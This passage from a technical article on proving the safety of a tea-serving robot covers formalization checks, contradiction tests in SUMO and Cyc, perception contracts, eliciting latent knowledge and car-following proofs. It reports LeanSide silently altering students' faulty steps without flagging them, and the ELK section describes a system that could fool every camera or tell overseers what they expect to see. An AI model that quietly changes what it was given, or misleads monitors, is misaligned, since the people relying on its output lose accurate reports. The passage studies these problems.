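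Results on flawed input are also less encouraging. Of the 117 incorrect steps that students gave *LeanSide*, experts judged 22 to be unfaithfully translated, most often because the system had corrected the student's mistake without flagging it. If a student multiplied two matrices whose sizes didn't match, for example, Lean rejected the statement and LeanSide revised it until Lean accepted it, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning. An engineer who enters a faulty rule may likewise get back a sensible formula and never learn that the written rule, which everyone else is reading, is wrong.

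### Partial checks

One can still catch many errors without a reference. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett have a model translate a rule into logic, back into English, and into logic again. If a solver finds that the two formulas differ, some step changed the meaning. Before any repairs, the formulas agreed for 45 to 67 per cent of the rules, depending on the model (Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2) and the body of law. After up to three rounds in which a model identified the faulty step and redid it, they agreed for 79 to 95 per cent.

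Agreement is only moderate evidence, though. A separate, smaller model compared the original rules with the English back-translations. It found them unrelated or contradictory for about 16 per cent of the rules whose formulas agreed, against 29 per cent of the others. That model makes mistakes, but checking for agreement can also miss errors. Suppose the rule is "never put hot tea on a table that is low or has a cloth", and the translating model leaves "or has a cloth" out of the formula. The back-translation will be "never put hot tea on a low table", which leads to the same formula again, so the check passes.

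For 26 of the rules, no repair method worked. Exceptions were one difficulty. Limits that depend on another quantity were also difficult, because the model often left out the dependency. For example, the limit on how hard the robot may brake depends on how full the cup is.

Checking phrase by phrase might reveal the missing tablecloth. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark for such checks, with 4,982 links between English phrases and parts of formulas. They find that links which depend on context are still difficult to recover.

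Another approach is to have several models write independent drafts and use a solver to find where they differ. Given "Distance" and "Reach", the solver would produce a counterexample, such as a hot drink 80 centimetres from a child who can't reach it. An engineer can then ask the parents whether the robot may put tea on a shelf above the child's head, a question they can answer without knowing logic. Lahiri describes a system called TiCoder that does this for programs by asking about inputs for which different drafts give different outputs. In a study with 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40 to 84 per cent. But the method finds only disagreements, so if every draft leaves out the fact that steam can scald, nobody will ask the parents about it.

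One can also test a specification on examples. It should accept a correct outcome and reject an altered, incorrect version of it. Lahiri applies this to a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but it only required that everything in the result be in both lists, without repetitions, so an empty result always satisfied it. "Every cup that the robot delivers is full" has the same flaw, because it is true of a robot that never delivers anything. For the tea robot, one could take a recording of a good trip, change it so that the tea ends up in the child's lap, and check whether the specification rejects it. This method only finds flaws that the chosen alterations expose.

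Finally, a model can help human reviewers choose which formulas to check first. In their audit, Brunello and colleagues used Gemma to check whether each formula was correct. It approved about half of them, and more than 97 per cent of those were correct. By starting with the rest, a reviewer could bring FOLIO to 90 per cent accuracy after checking a fifth of the entries. For a safety proof, somebody would still have to read the approved formulas, because up to one in 33 may be wrong.

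Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett warn that even formulas that pass their check shouldn't be used in safety-critical systems until an independent expert has reviewed them. Such a review may be feasible for one home, since reading 200 axioms at ten minutes each takes about 33 hours. Engineers can also run tests for contradictions and gaps. The reviewer would do roughly what Cyc's staff did, but only for the axioms of one kitchen and living room. But reading the axioms doesn't reveal which ones are missing.

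## Testing the description for contradictions and gaps

A reviewer can judge whether each of 200 axioms is true by reading them one at a time. Contradictions are harder to see because they can arise from several axioms that each look reasonable. *A Theory of Interactive Debugging of Knowledge Bases in Monotonic Logics* (2016) gives an example with only five formulas, including "Pam is a secretary", and suggests that even experienced engineers could write something similar without noticing the contradiction.

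### Proving anything from a contradiction

The two engineers' statements about the thermos entail both that the thermos in the kitchen, t1, has a seal and that it doesn't. A prover then needs only three lines to show that the robot is safe:

1. HasSeal(t1)
2. HasSeal(t1) ∨ Safe(robot)
3. Safe(robot)

Line 2 follows from line 1 because "A or B" is true whenever A is. Line 3 follows from line 2 and ¬HasSeal(t1). Neither step uses any fact about the robot.

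The same steps also prove ¬Safe(robot), so one test is to run a prover on both the guarantee and its negation. If it proves both, the axioms contradict each other. The language model in *Sequent-Prover* (2026) uses this test. In one problem with 24 facts and rules about seven people, it found that a hypothesis and its negation both conflicted with the premises, then confirmed that the premises contradicted each other.

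Another test is to inspect the proof. Most provers assume the opposite of the claim and look for a contradiction. If the contradiction they find doesn't depend on that assumption, it was already in the axioms and the proof is worthless, as Pease and Schulz point out in *Contradiction Detection and Repair in a Large Theory*.

These tests can reveal a contradiction but can't rule one out, because a prover may run forever when there is nothing to find. To show that axioms are consistent, one has to produce a situation in which they are all true. Programs called model finders can do this for small descriptions, but SUMO is far too large for them. Adam Pease, SUMO's technical editor, has sponsored TPTP's *The SUMO $100 Challenges*, which reward people who verify that SUMO is consistent or report a contradiction.

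### What provers found in SUMO and Cyc

SUMO is usually too large for a prover to search all at once. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Large First-Order Knowledge Bases*, Schulz, Sutcliffe and colleagues therefore had a program pick one symbol at a time and collect axioms related to it. This produced 48,600 overlapping subsets, and a prover had three seconds to check each one. It found contradictions in 653 subsets, showed that 6,566 were consistent, and ran out of time on the other 85 per cent. All 653 contradictions involved the same faulty definition of the union of two classes, and the prover found no more after that definition was removed.

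They also found two contradictions in part of OpenCyc. One involved a pair of axioms that mixed up periods of time with geographical regions. Tammet observes that other commonsense knowledge bases would become contradictory if someone added obvious statements such as "a cat is not a dog", so some descriptions may be consistent only because they leave so much out.

Pease and Schulz later searched for contradictions in a larger version of SUMO, which came to about two million formulas after translation. After more than a day, a prover found one, with a 120-step proof involving the United Nations and cyclones in the Southern Ocean. The mistake was an axiom that anything located in an air stream is a gas, which is false of birds. Changing "located in" to "part of" removed the contradiction. They report that better provers have found a few contradictions in most years, although people had been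 using SUMO successfully all along. According to Ontology Portal's *What's New*, a prover built specially for SUMO came out in July 2026, so more contradictions may be found.

Some statements in SUMO have been tested less because they go beyond first-order logic. Brown, Pease and Urban (2023), in *Translating SUMO-K to Higher-Order Set Theory*, extended the search to some of them, but their translation leaves out SUMO's operators for time, probability, and notions such as necessity. A description of a robot carrying tea would need at least the operators for time.

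A prover's failure to find a contradiction is weak evidence that the axioms are correct. Schulz and colleagues tested this on Mizar, a large library of formal mathematics, by deleting the condition "is not empty" from more than 6,000 statements. They then repeatedly searched for contradictions and repaired the statements responsible. After 15 rounds they had found 53 of the damaged statements, and a second prover found 29 more. More than 3,000 remained in the subsets they had tested, though some of these may be true even without the condition.

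A different kind of test starts from individual axioms. In *Automatic White-Box Testing of First-Order Logic Ontologies*, Álvez, Hermo and colleagues (2017) generated statements that shouldn't follow from Adimen-SUMO, a first-order logic version of most of SUMO. For an axiom "if A, then B", one such statement is "A is never true". Provers derived 7,991 of the 7,996 statements. Since the statements come in opposite pairs, the axioms must have contradicted each other. An earlier test of the same version, using questions with known answers, had found no defects.

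The repairs took nine rounds and covered 21 typing errors, 17 incorrect axioms, 3 redundant axioms and 47 redundant parts of axioms. One typing error was a wrong variable that classified the act of conducting, rather than the thing conducted, as an orchestra. From the corrected version, provers derived none of the 8,010 new test statements. But almost half of the axioms were not used in any proof the provers found, so these tests provide little evidence about them.

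### Near and far

Axioms can also be consistent and true but mean too little. Hobbs and Gordon describe an early version of a popular ontology in which "near" had only one property, that it is symmetric:

∀x ∀y (Near(x, y) → Near(y, x))

The same is true of "far". Hobbs and Gordon add that people often make the same criticism of OpenCyc, whose plain-language descriptions of predicates contain much more than its axioms do.

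A theorem is true on every reading that makes the axioms true, so a proof about Near holds even if the axioms also allow Near to mean "far". But people can use the symbol in different ways without causing a contradiction. If the engineer who writes the braking axioms takes Near to mean "within three metres", and the engineer who programs the camera takes it to mean "within one metre", the robot will start braking too late.

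An axiom that everything is near itself would rule out "far", but not "weighs the same as". It is safer to define the symbol by a measurement:

Near(x, y, t) ↔ distance(x, y, t) < 3

To find other gaps, an engineer can look for unintended models, which are situations where every axiom is true but something is absurd. Alloy, a tool developed at MIT, generates small situations and draws them as diagrams. For the tea robot, the diagrams might show a cup inside itself, or tea in two rooms at once. The robot and the child might be the same object, because first-order logic doesn't assume that different names stand for different things. Each absurdity points to a missing axiom, which the engineer can add before generating more situations.

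An engineer can also check for a particular absurdity, for instance by adding "the tea has left the cup and is nowhere" to the description and having a tool search for a situation that fits. But a tool that generates only small situations will miss a fault that arises only in situations with six or more people, and the engineer has to recognise an absurdity to fix it.

### Competency questions

Competency questions test whether the axioms entail the answers the engineer already knows to be right. For example, if the robot turns a full, open cup upside down, is the cup still full? SUMO has had about 50 such tests since 2007. Its developers also use them to detect when a change removes a conclusion that used to follow.

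Álvez, Gonzalez-Dios and Rigau (2020), in *Applying the Closed World Assumption to SUMO-based FOL Ontologies for Effective Commonsense Reasoning*, tested Adimen-SUMO on 14,324 questions generated from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. "Drinking water is a beverage", for example, became the question of whether anything is both water and a beverage. A prover, given five minutes to prove each answer and five minutes to prove its opposite, settled 50.9 per cent of the questions.

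Many of the others failed because of missing knowledge. For up to 28 per cent of all pairs of classes, such as sandwiches and sentient agents, the axioms do not determine whether the two overlap. The researchers tried closing these gaps by assuming either that such pairs never overlap or that they always do. In both cases, they also assumed that one class is a subclass of another only if the axioms entail it.

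| Pairs the axioms leave open | Questions settled | Newly settled as WordNet implies | Newly settled the opposite way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay open | 50.9% | | |
| Never overlap | 68.3% | 412 | 2,724 |
| Always overlap | 66.3% | 2,684 | 133 |

Álvez, Gonzalez-Dios and Rigau report an improvement of more than 50 per cent, but this counts every question that either version settled, rightly or wrongly. The assumption that unlisted overlaps don't exist settled the most questions, but 87 per cent of the new answers were the opposite of what WordNet implies. That assumption implies, for example, that drinking water is not a beverage. The other assumption gave mostly expected answers, but it implies that some sandwiches are sentient agents.

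An unanswered question doesn't always mean that an axiom is missing. *Black-box Testing of First-Order Logic Ontologies Using WordNet* (2017) checked a sample by hand and found some faulty links between WordNet and SUMO, and some answers that followed from the axioms but that the provers had missed.

For the tea robot, the corresponding assumption is that tea can reach a child only in the ways the axioms list. This assumption would let many more safety proofs succeed, including some with false conclusions. It is better to leave such questions open and have an engineer settle each one.

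### Empty guarantees

One of the incorrect axioms in Adimen-SUMO was that any two members of a brood are siblings. In logic, "any two members" includes the same member counted twice, so this axiom implies that every member is its own sibling. Another axiom is that nothing is its own sibling. Together they entail that no brood has any members, although the two axioms don't contradict each other.

A description of a living room could easily contain the same mistake. Suppose an engineer wants to record that people don't overlap, and writes that the centres of any two people in the room are more than 20 centimetres apart:

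∀p ∀q ∀t (InRoom(p, t) ∧ InRoom(q, t) → distance(p, q, t) > 0.2)

If p and q are the same child, the distance is zero, so the formula entails that this child isn't in the room. It entails the same of everyone else. A prover can now easily prove the guarantee

∀p ∀t (Child(p) ∧ InRoom(p, t) → ¬Scalds(robot, p, t))

because its condition is never true. The proof would work equally well for a robot that threw tea at people. A search for contradictions won't find the mistake, because all the axioms can be true of an empty room.

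An engineer can detect an empty guarantee in three simple ways. The first is to use a prover to check whether the condition is impossible. The second is to use it to try to prove something absurd under the same condition, such as "if a child is in the room, the robot scalds that child". The third is to use a model finder to search for a situation in which a child is in the room, the robot is carrying hot tea and all the axioms are true. This last way is the most informative because the engineer can check that the situation resembles a real trip.

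Álvez, Hermo and colleagues found a more extreme case in a first-order version of DOLCE. A prover had shown that this version was consistent, but adding any particular object led to a contradiction, so it could not be used to describe anything.

Empty guarantees are common in practice. In 1997, Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM reported that about 20 per cent of specifications for a new hardware design typically passed for empty reasons in the first rounds of checking, and that these cases always pointed to a real problem.

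### Hazards without a symbol

Suppose the description has no symbol for steam, and one of its axioms is that people are scalded only if hot liquid touches them. The axiom is false because steam also scalds people, but none of the tests above can reveal this. A prover compares the axioms with other formulas, and a model finder generates situations from the symbols it has. Neither can add a symbol for steam, so a person has to think of it.

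Hazard analysis is a systematic way to look for gaps in the description. In a HAZOP study, which the chemical industry developed in the 1960s, a group applies a list of guide words to each step of a process. For "the robot carries a cup of tea to the table", "more" might suggest a cup that is too full, "reverse" a trip back to the kitchen with half the tea left, and "other than" a cup of soup. The group should include people who know children and kitchens as well as engineers.

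Incident records add accidents that the group might not think of. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, for example, collects reports of injuries involving consumer products from about 100 hospital emergency departments, each with a short description of what happened. But the relevant records are mostly about people carrying their own tea, and contain little about hazards that a robot introduces, such as a child trying to ride on it.

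Two groups can estimate how many hazards are still missing by making separate lists and comparing them. Suppose one group lists 40 hazards, the other lists 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second group found half of the first group's hazards. If it also found half of all hazards, there are about 60 in total. The two lists together contain 50, so about 10 are missing. The true number missing is probably higher, because both groups tend to think of the obvious hazards.

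### A checklist for five axioms

Suppose the robot now carries the tea in a closed flask and opens it only after the tea has cooled to 44 °C. The following axioms cover one trip, from when the robot has filled, closed and wiped the flask until it has poured the tea:

- Scald: Scalded(p, t) → Exposed(t)
- Seal: Exposed(t) → Opened(t) ∨ Broken(t)
- Lid: Opened(t) → OpenedByRobot(t)
- Wait: OpenedByRobot(t) → Cool(t)
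- Cooling: Cool(t) → ¬Exposed(t)

Exposed(t) means that some tea hotter than 44 °C is not sealed in the flask at time t, and Cool(t) means that all the tea has cooled to 44 °C or less. Opened(t) means that someone or something has opened the flask by time t. Together the axioms entail the guarantee ¬Broken(t) → ¬Scalded(p, t), or "as long as the flask isn't broken, the tea scalds nobody", but one of the axioms is false.

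1. List the hazards and check that the description has symbols for them. The list might include a flask that breaks, a visitor who unscrews the lid, and a metal flask that is hot to the touch. There is no symbol for the temperature of the outside, so the guarantee doesn't cover burns from touching it. This step comes first because adding a symbol later means repeating the others.
2. Search for contradictions. With five axioms, it is easy to show that there are none by describing a situation in which they are all true. In this case, the flask is intact and closed, the tea is hot and nobody has been scalded.
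3. Check that the guarantee isn't empty. The situation in step 2 can include a child standing next to the robot, so the guarantee covers at least one realistic trip. The axioms also allow a scald if the flask breaks, so they don't rule out scalds altogether.
4. Turn each hazard into a competency question. Can a visitor open the flask before the robot does? The answer should be yes. But if the engineer adds Opened(noon) and ¬OpenedByRobot(noon), a prover finds a contradiction with Lid, so Lid is the false axiom.
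5. Look at some generated situations. In one, the robot has opened the flask but the flask has not been opened. The missing axiom is OpenedByRobot(t) → Opened(t). The guarantee doesn't depend on it, but a later proof might.
6. Correct the axioms and repeat the tests. If Lid also allows a person to open the flask, the guarantee no longer follows, which is right, because a visitor could pour out hot tea.

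The engineer can restore the guarantee by using a flask whose lid stays locked until the tea has cooled, and replacing Lid with Opened(t) → Cool(t). The engineer can test this claim about the lock by filling the flask with boiling water and trying to open it. The guarantee still applies only while the flask is unbroken, so the robot also needs a way to detect a crack.

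## Connecting the terms to sensors

The robot could connect the symbol Broken to a scale in its gripper, since a leaking flask gets lighter. Child is much harder to connect to a sensor. Suppose the family insists on an open cup, and an engineer proves that the robot carries one only while no child is in the room. This proof protects a real child only if the robot's software recognises the child as one.

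In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the general difficulty the symbol grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) recounts his best-known illustration, in which someone tries to learn Chinese from only a Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more Chinese characters. In the same way, axioms can define Toddler in terms of Child, and Child in terms of Person and Age, but definitions alone never connect these terms to an actual toddler in the living room.

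*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes Harnad's own solution as connecting a basic set of symbols to perception and building the rest by combining them. The tea robot could connect Child, HotDrink and distance to its sensors, and define "a hot drink within a child's reach" from those. But an error in how Child is connected to the sensors would carry over to every symbol defined using Child.

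*How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) separates the question of how symbols connect to physical reality from the broader question of how they can mean anything to the machine. A safety proof needs an answer only to the first. A measuring instrument can connect some symbols to reality, such as "cool", but no instrument measures whether something is a child. If a thermometer is accurate to within 1 °C, the robot can treat tea as cool once the reading is 43 °C, because the tea is then at most 44 °C.

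### A classifier without a definition

Usually, a person writes the predicate and a trained classifier decides when it holds. In *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026), for example, a model that accepts images tags an object as "metal", and the software then assigns the object to the formal class MetallicObject, after which ordinary logic applies.

A verifier can check that logic, but it has no specification to check the classifier against. To verify a sorting program, one proves that its output always meets the definition of "sorted". Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, ask what the specification would be for the part of a self-driving car that distinguishes people from other objects. It would have to be a formula over pixels that is true of exactly the images that show a person, including a child seen from behind, in a snowsuit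 or half hidden by a sofa. A one-megapixel colour image consists of three million numbers with 256 possible values each, so the number of possible images has more than seven million digits. Anyone who had the formula could run it instead of the classifier.

A life-size photograph of a child can produce the same image as a real child standing in a doorway, so any formula that uses only the image to determine whether a child is present is wrong in one of the two cases.

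Verifiers can prove narrower properties of a classifier, for instance that no sufficiently small change to a given image changes its answer. But if the classifier mistakes a child in that image for a cushion, the proof shows only that it will make the same mistake when the image is changed that slightly.

Seshia and colleagues recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead. For example, the rule "Keep a minimum distance from any object while moving" doesn't require a definition of a person. The tea robot could keep two metres away from anything that moves, which a depth camera can measure. But it would also avoid the cat, fail to keep its distance from a child who sits still, and have trouble serving the adult who ordered the tea.

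### Perception contracts

If the robot does need a classifier, an engineer can at least work out how accurate it has to be. A perception contract limits how far a reading may be from the truth. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) defines a contract M by two conditions, where M(x) is the set of readings permitted when the true state is x.

- Conformance: h(x, e) ∈ M(x), or "in every state x and environment e that the contract covers, the actual reading is a permitted one".
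- Correctness: f(x, g(y)) ∈ R for every y in M(x), or "if the robot is in one of the safe states R and acts on any permitted reading y, its next state is also in R".

Here h is the perception software, g chooses the robot's action, and f gives the next state. If both conditions hold and the robot starts in R, it never leaves R.

Suppose the robot has to stop before a running child reaches it. By the earlier calculation, it must react while the child is still 3.3 metres away. If the contract allows the distance reading to be up to half a metre too long, the robot should brake whenever the reading is 3.8 metres or less. When the child is within 3.3 metres, the reading can't be more than 3.8, so the robot brakes. An engineer can prove this without knowing how the classifier works.

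But that proof covers only correctness. Researchers use data to test whether the perception software conforms to the contract, because the software and its dependence on the surroundings are too complex for a proof. Experts also have to choose which conditions the contract covers. If they consider dim light but not mirrors, the contract may fail in a room with a mirror. If the classifier misses a child, there is no distance reading for that child, so a single miss breaks the contract.

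### Statistical guarantees

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), Peper, Miao and colleagues use measured error frequencies instead of a fixed limit. They record many readings in each of several hundred situations and calculate a range for how often each error occurs. A program then finds the lowest probability of success those ranges allow. Finally, they take new readings where the system will work and estimate how likely the ranges are to hold there. The result is a two-level guarantee, such as "with 70 per cent confidence, the system is safe with a probability of at least 99 per cent".

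They tried this on two simulated toy systems. In one, an agent has to reach a target without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of where the target is. The method guaranteed at least a 0.58 probability of success, and the agent succeeded in every trial run, so the bound was correct but loose. When the researchers added a large constant error to the estimates, the agent succeeded in about half of the runs at best, and the confidence that the old ranges still applied fell to zero in all ten cases. They left out smaller constant errors because they couldn't clearly classify those environments as familiar or changed, but a home is more likely to differ from the test site in small ways like these.

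The guarantee also depends on assumptions that a home may not meet. The engineer must know the robot's controller and physics, and the recordings must be independent samples from one environment. The model draws the effect of the environment afresh at each moment, so missing a child in one frame doesn't make a miss in the next more likely. If the camera misses a child in one frame out of ten, ten misses in a row should occur once in ten billion times. In a home, such a run is much more likely, because a blanket can hide a child for all ten frames. The reported confidence is also a median over all situations, so it can be high even if the readings are poor in the few situations where a child is half behind the sofa.

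### Finding "child" in a learned model

A learned simulator such as V-JEPA 2 represents the room as a long list of numbers, rather than with predicates that a person wrote, and predicts how those numbers will change. It has something like the symbols and constraints in the earlier definition of an ontology, but no labelling. To check "never scald a child" against its predictions, an engineer has to find out which combination of numbers stands for a child.

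There may be no such combination. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, points out that such a model's internal state is a learned summary of past observations, and that whether the summary is adequate depends on the question. If telling toddlers from large dolls never improved the model's predictions, the summary may not distinguish them.

Finding a concept inside a model that one didn't design is called the ontology identification problem. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains it with a machine meant to make diamonds. Diamond, unlike "child", has a precise definition: carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. But someone who knows this definition may still have no idea how to find diamonds in the machine's model.

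A working link between a term and the sensors can break when the machine's model changes. In Arbital's example, the programmers define diamonds in a model made of atoms, and then the machine discovers that atoms have parts. The definition refers to basic atoms, which the new model doesn't contain. Arbital predicts that a more ordinary case will come first, in which a machine finds a more efficient way to represent the same things. Retraining the tea robot's model could break the link for Child in this way.

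The obvious way to find the link is to train a second program to answer questions from the model's internal state, using scenes in which people can see whether a child is there. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain that this can go wrong because two different programs would answer correctly in every training scene. A "direct translator" reports what the model has inferred about the room, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person would answer after watching the video. Suppose a child is behind the sofa, and the model has inferred this from a faint shadow that people would overlook. The direct translator would report a child, but the human simulator would report an empty room. The training scenes give no reason to prefer the direct translator, and if people mislabelled some of them, the human simulator fits the labels better.

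Christiano and colleagues are looking for methods that work in the worst case and don't rely on adding cameras, because a system that chooses plans by how the results will look on camera might choose plans that fool every camera. For a robot that only carries tea along a fixed route, a second camera behind the sofa is still a cheap and sensible improvement.

Two papers have made some theoretical progress. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) proposed translating a goal from one model to another by matching the models' structure, including how states change after each action, and ignoring the labels. This method couldn't distinguish a child from a toy that moves and reacts in the same way. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which one agent's concept is guaranteed to translate into another's, even if the conditions hold only approximately. Roughly, the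 concept must account for everything that separate pieces of evidence have in common, and each piece must be enough to identify the concept. The temperature of well-stirred tea qualifies, because you can measure it from any spoonful, and once you know it, measuring one spoonful doesn't help you predict the temperature of another. "Child" fits less well, because a single piece of evidence, such as a foot sticking out from behind the sofa, may not be enough to distinguish a child from a doll.

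*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to research in which learned models have a measurable error and produce symbols that a verifier can use, but it presents combining these abilities in one agent as future work. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) says that learned models capture regularities such as gravity and object permanence, but concludes that machines still need structured knowledge of the physical and social world. None of this work provides a bound on how often a large video model's representation of "child" will be wrong in a real home. For now, an engineer would have to test that representation on labelled examples, as with an ordinary classifier.

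### How reliable current models are

Tests of general-purpose models give a rough idea of what classifiers can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. Several models answered incorrectly when shown a picture and asked how many of the coffee mugs in front had no steam rising from them.

The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a stricter score, which requires a model to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the five models averaged 86 per cent, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92 per cent. Across all 18 models, errors in visual perception caused 73 per cent of the wrong answers. In most of these, the model misjudged a position or direction, or miscounted objects. More reasoning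 did little to help on visual tasks. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort raised its strict score on them only from 67 to 70 per cent, compared with a rise from 55 to 97.5 per cent on mathematical and symbolic tasks.

These figures are not error rates for detecting children. The researchers chose questions that at least one model had failed, and individual people got about 9 per cent of a sample of them wrong. A dedicated detector with depth and heat sensors should do much better in an ordinary room.

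For a safety proof, the pattern of errors matters more than the rate. If each try failed independently about 3 per cent of the time, the five best models would get all 16 answers right in about 60 per cent of the groups. They did so in 86 per cent because their errors are concentrated on particular questions. Across all the models, about half the shortfall on the strict score came from questions that a model got wrong every time, so asking again would not have helped.

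Asking a different model may not help either. In one group of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports that eight models all failed the same 461 of 2,876 visual questions in each of three runs, including 62 per cent of the counting questions. These results predate the addition of a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, to the benchmark. Two detectors that each miss one child in a hundred may therefore often miss the same child.

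### Adding the two risks

On any trip, the robot's readings are either correct or wrong. This gives a simple limit on the risk:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm with correct readings) + P(wrong readings)

Suppose an engineer has proved that the robot scalds someone despite correct readings on at most one trip in 1,000,000, and that the only wrong readings are missed children, on one trip in 10,000. Then the limit is

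0.000001 + 0.0001 = 0.000101

or about one trip in 9,900. Even a perfect proof, which reduced the first term to zero, would improve this only to one in 10,000. For 100,000 robots that each make ten trips a day, the guarantee allows about 100 scalds a day, compared with one if the readings were always correct.

The real number should be lower, because most misses do no harm. If only one miss in 100 led to a scald, the second term would shrink to 0.000001 and the total to two in a million. But somebody has to justify that figure, and misses may be most common where they are most dangerous. A child crawling or coming out from behind the sofa is easy to miss and also likely to appear suddenly at close range.

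To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one miss in 100 leads to a scald, an engineer has to observe about 300 misses without a scald. If the detector misses once in 10,000 trips, that takes three million trips, as many as it would take to test the one-in-a-million scald rate directly, without any proof. The engineer can save time by switching off the detector and moving a child-sized dummy into the robot's path, but staged misses may not resemble real ones.

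Even to support a figure of one miss in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trips with a child present and no misses. Someone also has to review the recordings, because the robot can't detect its own misses. Making the detector more sensitive reduces misses but produces more false alarms, and a detector that always reports a child would keep the robot from ever delivering tea.

### Monitoring while the robot works

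A run-time monitor is a program that checks during operation whether the assumptions of a proof still hold. Seshia and colleagues recommend choosing assumptions that the system can monitor efficiently, even if weaker ones would be enough for the proof. Zou (2026) argues in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that such checks are necessary even when predictions are accurate. A system validated under particular conditions must keep checking whether those conditions still apply.

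The tea robot's monitor can detect that the room is too dark, that a sensor has stopped working, or that the camera and the heat sensor give conflicting readings. It can also check readings against the world model. If the camera takes 30 frames per second and a child runs at no more than 5 metres per second, the child moves at most 17 centimetres between frames. If the distance reading drops from four metres to two in one frame, either a reading was wrong or a second child has appeared.

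The monitor can't compare a reading with the child's true position, because that position is unknown. Miao and colleagues instead use a perception contract in reverse, to find every true state that could have produced the reading. If the reading is 4 metres, the child may be only 3.5 metres away, so the robot acts as if the distance is 3.5 metres.

They tested this in simulation on 45 driving scenarios in which a camera-based cruise control had become unsafe. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them (73 per cent) and made these drives only 2.8 per cent longer on average. It failed in the other 12, probably because the reversed contract, which the researchers had learned from data, didn't cover all the errors that occurred.

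A monitor also misses any error that leaves its signals looking normal. A child asleep under a thick blanket may look like a cushion on camera and barely register on the heat sensor. The two sensors' readings then agree, neither changes suddenly, and the monitor reports no problem.

When a monitor raises an alarm, the robot can hand over to a simpler backup controller or ask a person. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* treats asking a person as a last resort, after automatic checks have failed, because small perception errors are inevitable and a robot that keeps asking questions is a nuisance.

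The locked flask avoids much of this difficulty. Its guarantee doesn't depend on recognising children, so a missed child can't make it false.

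## Proving safety for cars, aircraft and other physical systems

The flask's guarantee is easy to prove because it involves only a lid, a temperature and a crack. Engineers have proved safety properties of cars, aircraft and operating systems in much the same way, by choosing a hazard that depends on a few measurable quantities and leaving the rest of everyday life out of the model.

### The gap to the car ahead

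A car that follows another needs enough room for sudden braking. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, calculated how much. They wrote the paper at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and call their approach responsibility-sensitive safety, or RSS. In their worst case, the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind speeds up for its whole response time and then brakes only moderately. The minimum gap is

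d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

or zero if this is negative. Here v is the speed of the car behind, u is the speed of the car ahead and ρ is the response time. The car behind accelerates by at most a during that time and then brakes by at least b. The car ahead brakes by at most B.

Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². During its response time the car behind covers 10 metres, plus 0.25 metres because it speeds up. It is then driving at 21 m/s and needs another 21² / 8 = 55.1 metres to stop. The car ahead stops within 20² / 16 = 25 metres. The gap therefore has to be 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres.

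The proof has two parts. First, the car ahead brakes harder, so once the two speeds are equal, the car behind is faster until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the formula covers both. Second, whenever the gap becomes too small, the car behind has to brake as described until the gap is large enough again or the car has stopped, and a stopped car may not set off until the gap is safe. No collision can happen during or between these episodes, so none ever happens.

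This argument holds whether the driver ahead is braking for a deer, a traffic light or a dropped phone. To account for the braking, the model needs only the number B, not axioms about its cause.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails if the car ahead brakes harder than assumed. If that car can brake at 10 m/s², the minimum gap is 45.4 metres, and a car that keeps only 40.4 metres could hit it at about 23 km/h while following its rule perfectly. The most cautious assumption, that the car ahead can stop instantly, requires a gap of 65.4 metres. With cars 4.5 metres long, this would cut the capacity of a lane from about 1,600 cars an hour to about 1,000. The researchers want regulators to choose the values.

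Other assumptions are easier to miss. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind RSS, notes that one of its proofs also assumes "no comet", which none of the stated principles covers. A more likely example is a car hitting a fallen tree, which would stop it much faster than its brakes could.

The safe gap also depends on the road surface. On packed snow with a friction coefficient of 0.3, the car behind can brake at only about 2.9 m/s². If the car ahead has already reached cleared road, the gap has to be 60 metres. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) finds that such variation makes it hard to keep a car both safe and free to move. A car that always allowed for snow would leave unnecessarily long gaps on dry roads.

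*VLM-CASE* (2026) adjusts the formula to the conditions, lowering b when the reported surface is slippery and adding extra distance when visibility is poor. This avoids unnecessary caution, but the guarantee now also requires the software to recognise snow.

### What the car proof promises

The safety guarantee in RSS is that the car never causes an accident, though it may still be in one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car on a motorway with others on every side. If one of them swerves into it, it has nowhere to go, and it could rule out such a collision only by staying parked. In RSS, driving conventions such as "right-of-way is given, not taken" determine who caused an accident, which is much easier than defining causation in general.

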